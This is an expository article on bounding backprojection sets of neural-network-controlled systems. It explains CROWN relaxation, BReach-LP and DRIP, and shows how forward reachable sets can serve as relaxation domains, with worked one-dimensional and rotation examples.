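# Bounding backprojection sets of neural network controllers by combining forward and backward analysis

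## Backprojection sets and the bounds they depend on

Backward reachability analysis checks whether a controlled system, such as a robot or an aircraft, can get into a state it must avoid. It starts from those states, usually the inside of an obstacle, and works out which earlier states lead to them. A system that starts anywhere else is safe for as many steps as the analysis covers. Forward reachability analysis starts from the states in which the system may begin and computes where it can go. For classical controllers, engineers can switch between the two with little more than a change of variables. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) explained in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* that this fails for neural network controllers because a network generally has no inverse, so one cannot propagate a set of outputs back through it to recover the set of inputs.

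Researchers get around this by bounding the network from above and below with linear functions, which are easy to handle in either direction. Because the network is not linear, these bounds hold only over a limited region of states, which researchers must choose before the analysis begins. The region must contain the set they are trying to find. The answer can be wrong if the region is too small, while too large a region gives a correct answer that may be too loose to use.

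Backward analysis is worth the extra effort because forward analysis can fail on cases that look easy. In *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Everett and How (2022) trained a small network (two hidden layers of ten neurons) to steer a simulated ground robot around a square obstacle. From one starting region, the robot sometimes passes above the obstacle and sometimes below it. Their forward analysis enclosed all the possible positions at each step in a single box. As the two groups of trajectories diverged, the box also covered the obstacle between them, so the analysis could not rule out a collision that never happens. Splitting the starting region would help only if the split exactly followed the line where the controller switches between passing above and below. Working backward from the obstacle over the same nine steps produced sets that never touched the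 starting region, which proves that the robot cannot hit the obstacle from there within those steps. The backward analysis took 2.35 seconds and the forward analysis took 0.5 seconds.

### The closed loop and its sets

Write x for the state of the system (position and velocity, say), u for the control input, and x' for the state one step later. The plant, meaning the physical system without its controller, turns a state and an input into the next state. In the linear case

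x' = Ax + Bu + c,

where A and B are known matrices and c is a known vector. The controller is a network π that takes in the state and puts out the input, so u = π(x). Plant and controller together make up the closed loop, a single map f with f(x) = Ax + Bπ(x) + c.

Now fix a target set T, here the obstacle. Its one-step backprojection set, or BP set, is

P = { x : f(x) ∈ T },

the states that the closed loop sends into T in one step under this controller and no other. The t-step BP set holds the states that land in T after exactly t steps. The backreachable set, or BR set, has a weaker condition:

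R = { x : Ax + Bu + c ∈ T for some admissible u }.

R does not depend on the network, because its definition allows any input within the control limits, including inputs the controller would never choose in a given state.

Every state in P is also in R, because π(x) is one of the admissible inputs. This assumes that the controller's output stays within its limits, and *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) includes this assumption in its definitions. If a network can exceed the limits and nothing clips its output, R may miss part of P, and the results that rely on the inclusion are no longer guaranteed.

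Terminology varies between papers. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses "backward reachable set" for the states that reach the target under the actual controller, which is the BP set, not the BR set. Its plants also include disturbances, so one state can have many successors. The paper therefore distinguishes the may-reachable set, where at least one disturbance leads into the target, from the must-reachable set, where every disturbance does. The may-reachable set is the relevant one for obstacle avoidance.

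Rober, Everett and How describe computing P exactly as intractable for the networks of interest, so algorithms return an over-approximation, P̄, a larger set that contains P. If a state x lies outside P̄ for step t, it also lies outside P, so a system that starts at x cannot be in the target at step t. Proving safety over a whole horizon this way requires that the starting set intersect neither the target nor P̄ for any step up to the last. *BernBRS* (2026), a paper on networks with Bernstein polynomial activations, puts this use first among the purposes of backward analysis. It describes isolating the starting conditions that lead to catastrophic failure and counting any state outside them as safe.

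The guarantee holds only when the starting set does not overlap P̄. If they overlap, the system may be unsafe, or the overlap may be due entirely to approximation error. Rober and colleagues tested their method on a robot controller with a deliberate training fault, and the BP estimates for the fifth and sixth steps overlapped the starting region. The simulated robot did reach the obstacle, in six seconds, but the overlap alone would not have proved that it would.

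(For a goal, the logic flips. An analyst who wants to show that a system will arrive somewhere needs an under-approximation, a set made up only of states that certainly lead there. Everett, Habibi and colleagues computed sets of this kind in 2021. Their formula requires that every control consistent with the bounds on the network leads to the target. For an obstacle the requirement has to be that some such control does, and so the formula did not carry over.)

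In practice, the user must also supply an operating region that contains every state the system could realistically occupy. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, a longer treatment of the same methods, point out that a target set alone does not show which earlier states are practical. Without an operating region, the BP set would include states from which a vehicle could hit a distant obstacle only because it is moving unrealistically fast.

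A one-dimensional example is small enough to work through by hand. ReLU, a standard activation function, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take

- controller: u = −0.5 ReLU(x)
- plant: x' = x + u
- control limits: −2 ≤ u ≤ 0
- target: −0.5 ≤ x' ≤ 0.5

This closed loop leaves negative states unchanged and halves positive ones. A negative state therefore lands in the target only if it is already there, between −0.5 and 0. A positive state x lands in the target if x/2 is at most 0.5, which means x is at most 1. So the true BP set is [−0.5, 1].

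For the BR set, forget the controller and allow any input from −2 to 0. Since x = x' − u, the set consists of the target points plus anything from 0 to 2, which gives [−0.5, 2.5]. That is twice as long as the BP set. The state 2 shows the difference: an input of −2 would carry it to 0, in the middle of the target, but the controller applies only −1 and the system ends up at 1. (The controller does exceed its limits once x passes 4. From there the next state is above 2, nowhere near the target, so the inclusion of P in R survives.)

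### ReLU relaxation and CROWN

Even this tiny controller has no inverse, because an output of zero could come from any x below zero, with no lower bound. Larger networks are also hard to invert because their weight matrices are often singular or rank-deficient.

Exact methods for ReLU networks encode each neuron's on-off behaviour with integer variables or logical constraints, and their computation time grows quickly with network size. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) mention that the exact solver Reluplex takes several hours to answer a single query on a network of 300 neurons. Their own method, CROWN, computes bounds instead of an exact answer.

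Take one neuron whose input z lies somewhere in an interval [l, u]. (In this formula u is the upper end of the interval, not the control input; the literature uses the letter for both.) If l is at least 0, ReLU(z) is simply z. If u is at most 0, ReLU(z) is 0. Neither case involves any error. An unstable neuron, whose interval has zero in its interior, is the troublesome one, because the graph of ReLU has a kink there and no single line matches it. CROWN puts one line above the graph and one below:

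a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The slope a of the lower line can be chosen freely. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the graph. On the interval [−0.5, 2.5], the upper line is 2.5(z + 0.5)/3, or 0.833z + 0.417, and the lower line is z.

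A wider interval gives looser bounds because the upper line sits furthest above the graph at the kink, z = 0, where the gap is |l|u/(|l| + u), and this gap grows as either end moves outward. It is 0.417 on [−0.5, 2.5] and 5 on [−10, 10]. The gap also depends on where zero falls in the interval, since it can never exceed the smaller of |l| and u. An interval that only just crosses zero therefore has a small gap, however long it is.

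A real controller has many neurons in several layers, and CROWN handles them by substitution. The output is a linear function of the last hidden layer. To bound it from below, CROWN replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. The result is a linear function of the previous layer. Repeating this back to the input gives a linear lower bound on the control in terms of the state, and swapping the two choices gives an upper bound.

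Each neuron's lines depend on its own interval, so CROWN must first compute these intervals, called intermediate bounds. It does this by running the same procedure on the first layer, then on the first two, and so on. Loose bounds in an early layer widen the intervals in later layers, which makes their lines looser too. The computation needs no optimization solver. For m layers of n neurons, its running time grows as m²n³, and Zhang and colleagues report that it takes about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons.

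The running example has a single neuron, and its output weight is −0.5. The weight is negative, so ReLU's upper line produces the lower bound on the control, and ReLU's lower line produces the upper bound:

−0.417x − 0.208 ≤ π(x) ≤ −0.5x, for x in [−0.5, 2.5].

### The missing domain

Those two inequalities hold on [−0.5, 2.5] but can fail outside it. At x = −1, the lower bound is 0.208, which is above the controller's actual output of 0. The relaxation domain is the set of states over which a relaxation must hold.

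In forward analysis, the analyst knows the set of current states and can use it as the domain of the relaxation. Backward analysis starts from the set of next states, and P is unknown. The relaxation must still hold at every state in P, so the analyst has to find a domain that contains P before computing P itself.

Guessing the domain is dangerous because the analysis can then clear a state that reaches the target. Suppose an analyst restricts the running example to the domain [−0.5, 0.8] because it looks about right. The computed set then cannot extend past 0.8, so the analysis wrongly clears the state 0.9, which goes to 0.45, inside the target.

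The cautious alternative is to relax over the whole operating region. If that region is [−10, 10], the upper line for ReLU becomes 0.5z + 5, the lower bound on the control becomes −0.25x − 2.5, and the next state satisfies 0.75x − 2.5 ≤ x' ≤ 0.5x. A state can be excluded only if this whole range misses the target, which leaves the interval [−1, 4]. This interval is sound but looser than the BR set, [−0.5, 2.5], which requires no analysis of the network. Akinwande and colleagues make a similar point about their paper's first formulation, which bounds the state only by the operating domain. They say the result is sound but conservative because the domain may be far larger than the set of states that can reach the target.

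So the BR set is a natural candidate for the domain. It contains P, depends only on the plant and the control limits, and takes little computation to bound when the plant is linear. Everett, Habibi and colleagues used it as the domain for their under-approximations in 2021, and warned that a large BR set could make the relaxation loose.

### BReach-LP

Rober, Everett and How applied the idea to obstacles with an algorithm called BReach-LP, which later work has used as the baseline. It relies on linear programs (LPs), which maximize or minimize a linear function subject to linear constraints and can be solved quickly.

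1. **Bound the BR set.** Ignore the network. For each state variable, solve one LP for its smallest value and one for its largest, subject to the plant equation, the control limits and the requirement that the next state lie in the target. The results form a box, R̄, around the BR set. In the running example the constraints are −0.5 ≤ x + u ≤ 0.5 and −2 ≤ u ≤ 0, and the two LPs return −0.5 and 2.5.

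2. **Relax the controller over that box.** Run CROWN with R̄ as the domain. In the example this gives −0.417x − 0.208 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x.

3. **Bound the BP set.** Solve the same pair of LPs for each state variable again, now with CROWN's two bounds in place of the control limits and with x confined to R̄. The resulting box is P̄.

The third step of the example takes two lines. To find the largest x, let the control push down as hard as its lower bound allows:

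x − 0.417x − 0.208 ≤ 0.5, so 0.583x ≤ 0.708, so x ≤ 1.214.

The smallest x is found with the control at its upper bound. The constraint is then x − 0.5x ≥ −0.5, which allows x as low as −1, but x must also lie in R̄, so the LP's minimum is −0.5. The result is P̄ = [−0.5, 1.214], where 1.214 is 17/14 rounded to three decimals.

The true set ends at 1, so the pass leaves an excess of 0.214. The approximation ratio, which is the length of the computed set divided by that of the true set, is 1.714/1.5, or about 1.14, compared with 2 for the BR set. One relaxation removes six-sevenths of the BR set's excess. The remaining excess causes false alarms. For example, a system that starts at 1.1 moves to 0.55 and misses the target, but the analysis cannot certify this.

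To see why the method is sound, take any state x in the true BP set. The controller's output π(x) is admissible and leads to the target, so x lies in the BR set and hence in R̄. CROWN's relaxation holds throughout R̄, so π(x) lies between its two bounds. The pair (x, π(x)) is therefore a feasible point of the LPs in step 3, and their minima and maxima must enclose it. If the relaxation is computed over a domain that omits part of P, its bounds are not guaranteed to hold on the omitted part and the argument fails, as happened with the guess of [−0.5, 0.8].

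The method's weakness is that the control limits determine its domain, and these limits may have little to do with what the controller does. If the limits in the example change from [−2, 0] to [−5, 0] and nothing else changes, the true BP set stays the same, but the BR set grows to [−0.5, 5.5]. The lines become looser, and the same three steps now return an upper limit of 1.346. Akinwande and colleagues raise this problem for real systems, where tight bounds on the controller's output are often hard to obtain.

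### Why the errors grow

For more than one step, BReach-LP repeats the procedure with its estimate P̄ as the new target. Any overestimation in P̄ therefore makes the next target too large.

In the running example, the true two-step BP set is [−0.5, 2], because a positive state is halved twice. BReach-LP starts its second step from [−0.5, 1.214]. The BR set for that target is [−0.5, 3.214], and relaxing over it gives an upper limit of 2.522. If the second step had started from the exact one-step set, [−0.5, 1], the limit would have been 2.125. So about 0.125 of the total excess of 0.522 comes from the new relaxation, and the rest is the first step's error, magnified. The error grows because this controller halves positive states at each forward step, so going backward enlarges both the states and their errors.

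In two or more dimensions, the boxes add another error, called the wrapping effect. Suppose a closed loop rotates the plane by 45 degrees at every step, and the target is an upright square of area 1. No relaxation is needed, so the boxes cause all the error. One step back, the true BP set is the same square standing on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it has area 2. The next step rotates this box instead of the square inside it and boxes the result, giving an area of 4, although the true two-step set is again an upright square of area 1. After eight steps, the true set is the original square, but the estimate has an area of 256.

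For linear plants, Rober, Katz and colleagues identify the same two sources of error, the relaxation of the network and the use of axis-aligned boxes. They note that boxing the set at every step compounds the error. Keeping several steps in one optimization problem and boxing the set only at the end reduces this error but makes the problems larger.

The growth can be severe on real controllers. Rober, Everett and How tested BReach-LP on a double integrator, a standard test system with a position and a velocity, controlled by a network with two hidden layers of five neurons. They measured the excess area of the estimate relative to the tightest rectangle around the true BP set. At the final step this error was 21.96, so the estimate had about 23 times the area of that rectangle. A further round of LPs, which requires each state to pass through the later estimates on its way to the target,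 reduced the error to 2.74 and raised the running time from 1.35 to 3.38 seconds. Both errors somewhat understate the excess over the true BP set, because a set that runs diagonally fills only part of its tightest rectangle.

Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei trace much of this looseness to the first domain, the BR set, which is often large. Linear bounds over a large domain are loose, so the BP estimate is loose too, and the looseness carries into each further step. Splitting the BR set into cells or encoding the network with integer variables helps, but they argue that the initial domain still limits these remedies. The domain can instead be any set that contains the BP set, including a BP estimate that the analysis has already computed. When the starting states are known, a forward reachable set can also narrow the search before any backward step begins.

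## Taking the first bounds from a forward reachable set

A relaxation has to hold only at the states the analysis must cover. If the analyst knows where the system starts, the analysis can leave out many states, because a state the system never visits cannot be part of a collision. The forward reachable set, which contains the states the closed loop can occupy at a given time, is therefore a third candidate for the first relaxation domain, alongside the operating region and the BR set.

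| First domain | What the analyst must know | Cost | When it is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating region | Limits on realistic states | None | Almost always, because most realistic states lead nowhere near the target |
| BR set | The plant and the control limits | Two LPs per state variable at each step, if the plant is linear | When the limits allow far more than the controller does |
| Forward reachable set | The plant, the controller and the initial set | One forward run | When the initial set is large, the run is long or the trajectories diverge |

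The BR set takes more computation for nonlinear plants. Rober and colleagues replace such a plant with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds, which turns the LPs into MILPs. These bounds hold only over a specified region, so the analysis still depends on the operating region.

A forward run does not need control limits, which is useful when these are unknown or too wide to help.

### Computing the forward sets

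X₀ is the initial set, F_s is the set of states the system can occupy at time s, and F̄_s is a computed set that contains F_s. Everett and colleagues (2021) described a fast way to compute F̄_{s+1} from F̄_s. They relax the controller over F̄_s to get linear lower and upper bounds on each control. To bound the next value of a state variable from above, they use a control's upper bound if increasing that control increases the variable, and its lower bound if increasing it decreases the variable. This gives a linear function of the current state, which they maximize over F̄_s. If F̄_s is a box, the maximum is at a corner, so a formula can replace the linear program.

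This method keeps each control tied to the state that produces it. In the running example, positive states are halved and negative ones don't change. If the system starts in [2.4, 3], every state is positive, so the neuron is active and the relaxation u = −0.5x is exact. The next state is 0.5x, and the forward set is [1.2, 1.5]. A cruder method would bound the control separately, between −1.5 and −1.2, and add that range to the range of the state. The resulting interval, [0.9, 1.8], is three times as long because this method pairs the state 2.4 with a control that the controller applies only at 3.

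These errors accumulate quickly. On a double integrator, Everett and colleagues compared their LP method with two methods that treat the network and the plant separately. On their measure of over-approximation error, the separate methods scored 654,556 and 70,218, while the LP method scored 1,590 and took 0.017 seconds. A method based on semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimization that takes more computation, reduced the error to 207 but took 42.57 seconds. Splitting the initial set into 16 pieces reduced the LP method's error to 34, with a run time of 0.263 seconds. So a forward set can be computed very quickly, but the result may be far too large to make a good domain. A large initial set makes this worse because the relaxation has to cover more states.

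### Matching forward times to backward steps

Suppose a trajectory x₀, x₁, …, x_k starts in X₀ and is in the target T at time k. Consider its state t steps before the hit. The system took k − t steps to get there from X₀, so the state lies in F_{k−t}. It will be in the target after t more steps, so it also lies in the t-step BP set, P_t. Therefore

x_{k−t} ∈ F_{k−t} ∩ P_t for every t from 0 to k.

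To check for a hit at time k, the relaxation at backward step t therefore has to hold only on this intersection. P_t is unknown, but F̄_{k−t} contains the intersection and is available before the backward run begins. The procedure for a given k is as follows.

1. Run the forward analysis from X₀ and store F̄₀, F̄₁, …, F̄_k. If F̄_k misses the target, no hit at time k is possible and the work is done.
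2. Otherwise, set Q₀ = T ∩ F̄_k.
3. For t = 1, 2, …, k, take F̄_{k−t} as the domain D_t. If reliable control limits exist, intersect it with the box around the BR set of Q_{t−1}, as BReach-LP would compute it.
4. Relax the controller over D_t. Then find the smallest and largest value of each state variable, subject to three constraints: the state lies in D_t, the control lies between its two bounds, and the next state lies in Q_{t−1}. The resulting box is Q_t.
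5. If the constraints have no solution at some step, no trajectory from X₀ is in the target at time k. If the run ends with a non-empty Q_k, the question stays open, and Q_k contains every starting state that could still be responsible for a hit.

The soundness proof uses induction on t. It assumes that a trajectory hits the target at time k and that its state x_{k−t+1} lies in Q_{t−1}. The preceding state, x_{k−t}, lies in D_t, so by the same argument as for BReach-LP it satisfies all the constraints and lies in Q_t. Since the trajectory's final state lies in Q₀, the induction carries back to x₀. A hit at time k therefore implies that every step has a solution, so finding any step without one rules out the hit. If the plant has disturbances, the proof still holds as long as both the forward and backward runs account for all of them.

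In the running example with X₀ = [2.4, 3] and the target [−0.5, 0.5], the system cannot be in the target at time 2, because the true two-step BP set ends at 2. BReach-LP fails to prove this. Its first pass takes its domain from the control limits and returns a set with an upper limit of 1.214, which overlaps the forward set [1.2, 1.5]. Its second pass raises the upper limit to 2.522, so the set overlaps X₀. If the domain is instead the forward set [1.2, 1.5], the neuron is active throughout and the relaxation is exact. A state can then enter the target only if 0.5x ≤ 0.5, which means x ≤ 1. The domain contains no such state, so one pass proves safety at time 2.

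Applying the forward set before the relaxation matters because intersecting with it afterwards removes states from the answer but does not tighten the loose bounds that produced them. Suppose the analyst first computes [−0.5, 1.214] from the control limits and then intersects it with [1.2, 1.5]. The interval [1.2, 1.214] remains. The states that lead to it run from 2.4 to about 2.43, all in the initial set, so another backward step does not help.

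The forward set must also match the time of the backward step. Every start in [2.4, 3] reaches the target at time 3. For example, a start at 2.4 goes to 1.2, then 0.6, then 0.3. For k = 3, the first backward step needs the forward set for time 2, which is [0.6, 0.75], and every state in it moves into the target at the next step. An analyst who used the set for time 1 by mistake would find no solution and wrongly declare the system safe at time 3.

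### One backward run per hit time, or one for all

To certify a horizon of N steps, the analyst must rule out a hit at every time from 1 to N. The same forward sets can be used for every hit time, but the backward domains differ. Running the backward analysis separately for each hit time takes up to 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2 steps, or 45 for a horizon of nine. The number is usually smaller, because a run ends as soon as the constraints have no solution, and the analyst can skip any time at which the forward set already misses the target. If an obstacle overlaps the forward boxes only at times 6 and 7, two runs are enough, and they take at most 13 backward steps in total.

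The alternative is a single run of N steps with larger domains. A state t steps before a hit can occur at any time from 0 to N − t, so the domain for backward step t has to contain F̄₀, F̄₁, …, F̄_{N−t}. In *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* (2007), Mitchell calls the states a system can occupy at a given time a reach set, and those it can occupy at any time up to then a reach tube. Separate runs use reach sets as domains, and the single run uses a box around a reach tube.

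In the running example, the single run loses no precision. For a horizon of two steps, the box around [2.4, 3] and [1.2, 1.5] is [1.2, 3]. The neuron is active throughout this interval, so one pass rules out a hit at both time 1 and time 2. In other systems, a single run can loosen the relaxation. Suppose a neuron's input lies between −3 and −2 at one time and between 2 and 3 at the next. The neuron is stable at each time, so a relaxation computed for each time is exact. Over the combined interval [−3, 3], the neuron is unstable, and the upper line rises 1.5 above the ReLU graph at zero.

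The single run also discards information about time. It may link a state that the system can occupy only at time 1 to a next state that it can occupy only at time 5, and so report a possible hit from a trajectory that does not exist. The analyst could sensibly try the single run first, then use separate runs only for the hit times it cannot rule out. Another option is to group neighbouring hit times, whose forward sets tend to be close together.

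### When the backward steps add something

The running example makes the method look more useful than it is, because forward analysis alone could have proved safety at time 2. One more forward step takes [1.2, 1.5] to [0.6, 0.75], which does not overlap the target.

If the sets were exact, the intersections of F_{k−t} and P_t would be either all empty or all non-empty, so it would make no difference whether the analyst worked forward, backward or from both ends. Suppose some state lies in both F_{k−t} and P_t for one value of t. One trajectory leads from the initial set to that state, and another leads from that state into the target. Joined together, they form a trajectory that hits the target at time k and passes through the intersection for every other value of t.

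Mitchell proved a similar equivalence for continuous systems and for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete jumps. A system is safe under every possible input exactly when its forward sets miss the target, or equivalently when its backward sets miss the initial set. The equivalence fails when the question is whether some choice of input would keep the system safe. In that case, only the backward reach tube always gives the right answer. This case does not arise for a trained network, because the network fixes the control and only disturbances remain free.

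Any gain from the combination therefore comes from reducing approximation error. The cruder forward method from before put the state at time 1 in [0.9, 1.8]. Another step of the same kind puts the state at time 2 in [0, 1.35]. This overlaps the target, so the forward analysis alone cannot rule out reaching it. The combined method then works backward from the target, using these loose forward sets as domains. Over [0.9, 1.8] the neuron is active, and the states that lead into the target are those from 0.9 to 1. To land between 0.9 and 1, a state at time 0 would have to lie between 1.8 and 2, but the initial set begins at 2.4, so the system cannot reach the target. The backward steps can show this because they recover the link between state and control that the forward method discarded.

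A better forward method would have avoided the trouble in this example, but boxes cause an error that is harder to avoid. An example is the earlier closed loop that rotates the plane 45 degrees counterclockwise at each step, with no network error. Both coordinates of the initial state lie between −1 and 1, and the target is the square where both coordinates lie between 1.5 and 2.7. After two steps, the initial square has turned 90 degrees and covers its original area, so the system misses the target.

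- **Forward only:** The box at time 1 reaches from −1.414 to 1.414 in each coordinate, and the box at time 2 from −2 to 2. The second box overlaps the target.
- **Backward only:** The box one step before the target runs from 2.12 to 3.82 in the first coordinate and from −0.85 to 0.85 in the second. The box two steps before it runs from 0.9 to 3.3 and from −3.3 to −0.9, and it overlaps a corner of the initial square.
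- **Combined:** A state at time 1 has a first coordinate of at most 1.414. To rotate into the target, it would need one of at least 2.12. No such state exists, so the system is safe at time 2.

Both one-way analyses fail because each has boxed a rotated set twice. The combined analysis compares the two boxes at time 1, when each has gone through this only once. (Akinwande and colleagues use the same effect when they divide the horizon between a forward and a backward run.)

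Real controllers also add relaxation error. A forward run has to relax the controller over everything the system might reach, while the backward steps need only the part from which the system can still reach the target. Forward sets are usually tightest near the initial set, and backward sets near the target. Matching the sets by time gives the late backward steps, where BReach-LP's accumulated error is largest, the earliest forward sets as their domains, and the last step uses X₀ itself, which involves no approximation.

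### Contracting systems

Some systems magnify errors on the way back, as the running example did. Going forward, the same system halves them at every step.

Mitchell studied this effect with sensitivity analysis, which measures how a small change in one state alters the states along its trajectory. If nearby trajectories converge in forward time, they diverge in backward time, and any numerical error grows as they do. His example was a toggle circuit, whose output should switch at half the rate of its input. Earlier work had verified the circuit with forward analysis, but Mitchell calculated that the error in a backward analysis could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ or more over the short interval he simulated. He traced this growth to the backward set itself, so a different algorithm for computing the same set would not prevent it.

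His calculation concerns small numerical errors, such as rounding, in continuous and hybrid systems. The errors in a BP estimate come from relaxation and boxing and start out much larger, but the same dynamics carry them backward. Many controllers are meant to contract the set of states, because they are designed to bring a range of starting states to one goal. For these controllers, a forward domain both tightens the relaxation and stops the backward estimate from growing past the states the system can reach.

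The forward set may not help when a system's trajectories spread apart. In the ground-robot example of Rober and colleagues, the forward box covered the obstacle. If such a box also covers the BR set around the obstacle, their intersection is just the BR set, so the forward run doesn't tighten the bounds at that step. It can still tighten them further back in time, once the matching forward time is early enough that the trajectories have not yet split.

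### Earlier work on combining the two directions

Combining forward and backward analysis is a much older idea than neural network controllers. It has a long history in abstract interpretation, a theory of sound approximation for computer programs that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s. A forward pass over-approximates the values a program can produce from its permitted inputs, and a backward pass over-approximates the values that can lead to a given error. Any execution that ends in the error must lie in both sets, so an analyst can intersect them and use the smaller set in another pass. The same reasoning applies to a closed loop, which can be treated as a very short program that runs repeatedly.

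Mitchell also mentions earlier work that combined the two directions to verify discrete systems, citing Stangier and Sidle (2004). Researchers who verify neural networks without a plant use related methods to tighten the bounds on individual neurons. Akinwande and colleagues give the example of a method that explicitly combines forward and backward analysis to verify graph neural networks that schedule computing jobs.

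Wang, Chen, Liu, Li and Yin presented *Verifying Neural Network Controlled Systems by Combining Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis* at the QRS software-reliability conference in 2025. Akinwande and colleagues cite it as exploring forward and backward reachability analysis for domain refinement in systems with a linear plant, which places it close to the scheme derived here. The small examples above prove that a forward domain can make a failed proof succeed, but they cannot show how often this happens with trained controllers or how much computing time it saves.

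### What the initial set costs

The sets Q_t are smaller than ordinary BP estimates partly because each one only has to enclose F_{k−t} ∩ P_t, while an ordinary estimate has to enclose all of P_t. In the running example, Q₁ for a hit at time 2 is empty, although the state 0.9 reaches the target in one step. That state is missing only because no trajectory from [2.4, 3] passes through it at time 1, so an empty Q₁ does not mean that no states are dangerous.

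The result therefore no longer applies when the initial set grows or moves. It still holds for a smaller initial set inside the old one, because the old forward sets still contain every trajectory. But if the start region in the example widened from [2.4, 3] to [1.8, 3], the forward set at time 1 would become [0.9, 1.5]. The states from 0.9 to 1 would lead into the target, so the system would be unsafe.

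An ordinary BP estimate does not have this limitation. The analyst can compute it once for an obstacle and compare it with any number of initial sets, which suits a robot that starts from many places in a fixed environment. If instead the start is fixed and the obstacles change, the analyst can keep the forward sets and repeat only the backward runs. Everett and colleagues similarly advise choosing between the two directions based on which of the two sets is known in advance and how often each one changes.

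## Shrinking the domain by repeated relaxation: the DRIP algorithm

An analyst who doesn't know where the system will start can't use forward reachable sets, but can still shrink the domain. BReach-LP's estimate of the BP set is usually much smaller than the BR set, and it can serve as the domain for a second relaxation. Everett and colleagues repeat this step in an algorithm called DRIP (Domain Refinement Iteration with Polytopes), which uses each estimate as the domain for the next. A polytope is a region with flat faces, such as a polygon in the plane. A box is a polytope whose faces line up with the axes.

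In the running example, one pass over the BR set [−0.5, 2.5] gave an upper limit of 1.214, while the true BP set ends at 1. Three more passes, each over the previous result, lower the limit to 1.048, 1.012 and 1.003.

### One round of refinement

DRIP handles linear plants and targets that are polytopes. Such a target can be written as

T = { y : h_j · y ≤ d_j for j = 1, …, q },

with one inequality for each of its q faces. The vector h_j gives the direction in which face j points, and d_j gives the limit in that direction. The algorithm for one time step is as follows.

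1. **Start from the BR set.** Compute a box around it, as BReach-LP does. Call this box E₀.
2. **Relax the closed loop over the current set E_i.** For each face of the target, run CROWN on h_j · f(x), which measures how far the next state lies in that face's direction. This gives a linear lower bound, w_j · x + e_j ≤ h_j · f(x), that holds for every x in E_i.
3. **Add the resulting half-spaces.** A state can enter the target only if h_j · f(x) ≤ d_j for every face, and so only if w_j · x + e_j ≤ d_j. Each of these inequalities describes a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Add them to the inequalities that already define E_i. The result is E_{i+1}.
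4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3** for a fixed number of rounds, or until the volume hardly changes.

To go further back in time, DRIP takes the finished estimate as the new target and starts again from that target's BR set.

The target in the running example has two faces, x' ≤ 0.5 and −x' ≤ 0.5. The first round repeats BReach-LP's calculation: the two faces give x ≤ 1.214 and x ≥ −1, and the starting box already requires x ≥ −0.5, so E₁ is [−0.5, 1.214]. The next rounds differ only in the upper line for ReLU, which gets closer to the graph as the domain shrinks:

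| Round | Domain | Gap between line and ReLU at x = 0 | Gap at x = 1 | New upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−0.5, 2.5] | 0.417 | 0.250 | 1.214 |
| 2 | [−0.5, 1.214] | 0.354 | 0.063 | 1.048 |
| 3 | [−0.5, 1.048] | 0.339 | 0.016 | 1.012 |
| 4 | [−0.5, 1.012] | 0.335 | 0.004 | 1.003 |

If the domain ends at U, the new upper limit is (3U + 1)/(2U + 2). Subtracting 1 from both sides shows that each round divides the excess over the true limit by 2(U + 1). This factor is 7 in the first round and falls toward 4 as U approaches 1. The approximation ratio is 1.14 after one round and about 1.002 after four.

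An analyst can stop after any round because every estimate is valid. DRiPy, the extension to nonlinear plants by Akinwande and colleagues, stops when a round shrinks the volume by less than a set fraction. With their 1 percent threshold, the algorithm would stop after round 4 in the running example.

### Why the argument is not circular

DRIP uses each estimate of the BP set to compute the next. The proof is by induction, and each round relies only on what the previous round established, so the argument is not circular.

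Let P be the true one-step BP set. The starting box E₀ contains the BR set, which contains P as long as the controller stays within its limits. Now suppose that E_i contains P, and take any state x in P. Then:

- x lies in E_i, so the relaxation holds there: w_j · x + e_j ≤ h_j · f(x).
- f(x) lies in the target, so h_j · f(x) ≤ d_j.
- Together these give w_j · x + e_j ≤ d_j for every face.

So x satisfies both the old and the new inequalities, which means it lies in E_{i+1}. Therefore, no round can remove a state that actually enters the target.

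The estimates are also nested, E₀ ⊇ E₁ ⊇ E₂ ⊇ …, because DRIP never discards an inequality. In the running example, the half-spaces from round 1 alone would allow states down to −1, outside the domain over which CROWN computed them. That set would still contain P, but it would be larger than necessary at the lower end. The next relaxation would have to cover the extra states and would give an upper limit of 1.067 instead of 1.048.

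The first set must contain every state that can reach the target, because refinement can't restore a missing state. Suppose the analyst starts from [−0.5, 0.8], which leaves out states between 0.8 and 1 that do reach the target. The relaxation over this interval gives x ≤ 0.944. This is above 0.8, so the estimate stays at [−0.5, 0.8] however many rounds the analyst runs. The estimate also stops changing when the algorithm converges correctly, so the analyst can't tell from this that states are missing.

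### Letting the target choose the directions

Refinement on its own would work with BReach-LP's boxes. DRIP also changes how the analysis describes the BP set.

A box can bound a set only along the axes. A general polytope can bound it more tightly, but requires a choice of face directions. DRIP computes these directions from the target by carrying each target face back through the relaxed closed loop, which gives one face of the estimate. CROWN produces the inequality for that face directly, so this step needs no linear program.

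In the example where the closed loop rotates the plane by 45 degrees, eight backward steps with boxes turned a square of area 1 into an estimate of area 256. With polytopes, carrying the face x₁' ≤ 1 of an upright square back one step gives a face slanted at 45 degrees, exactly where the true set has one. The same holds for the other three faces. This example has no network error, so the polytope estimate is exact after one step and still exact after eight.

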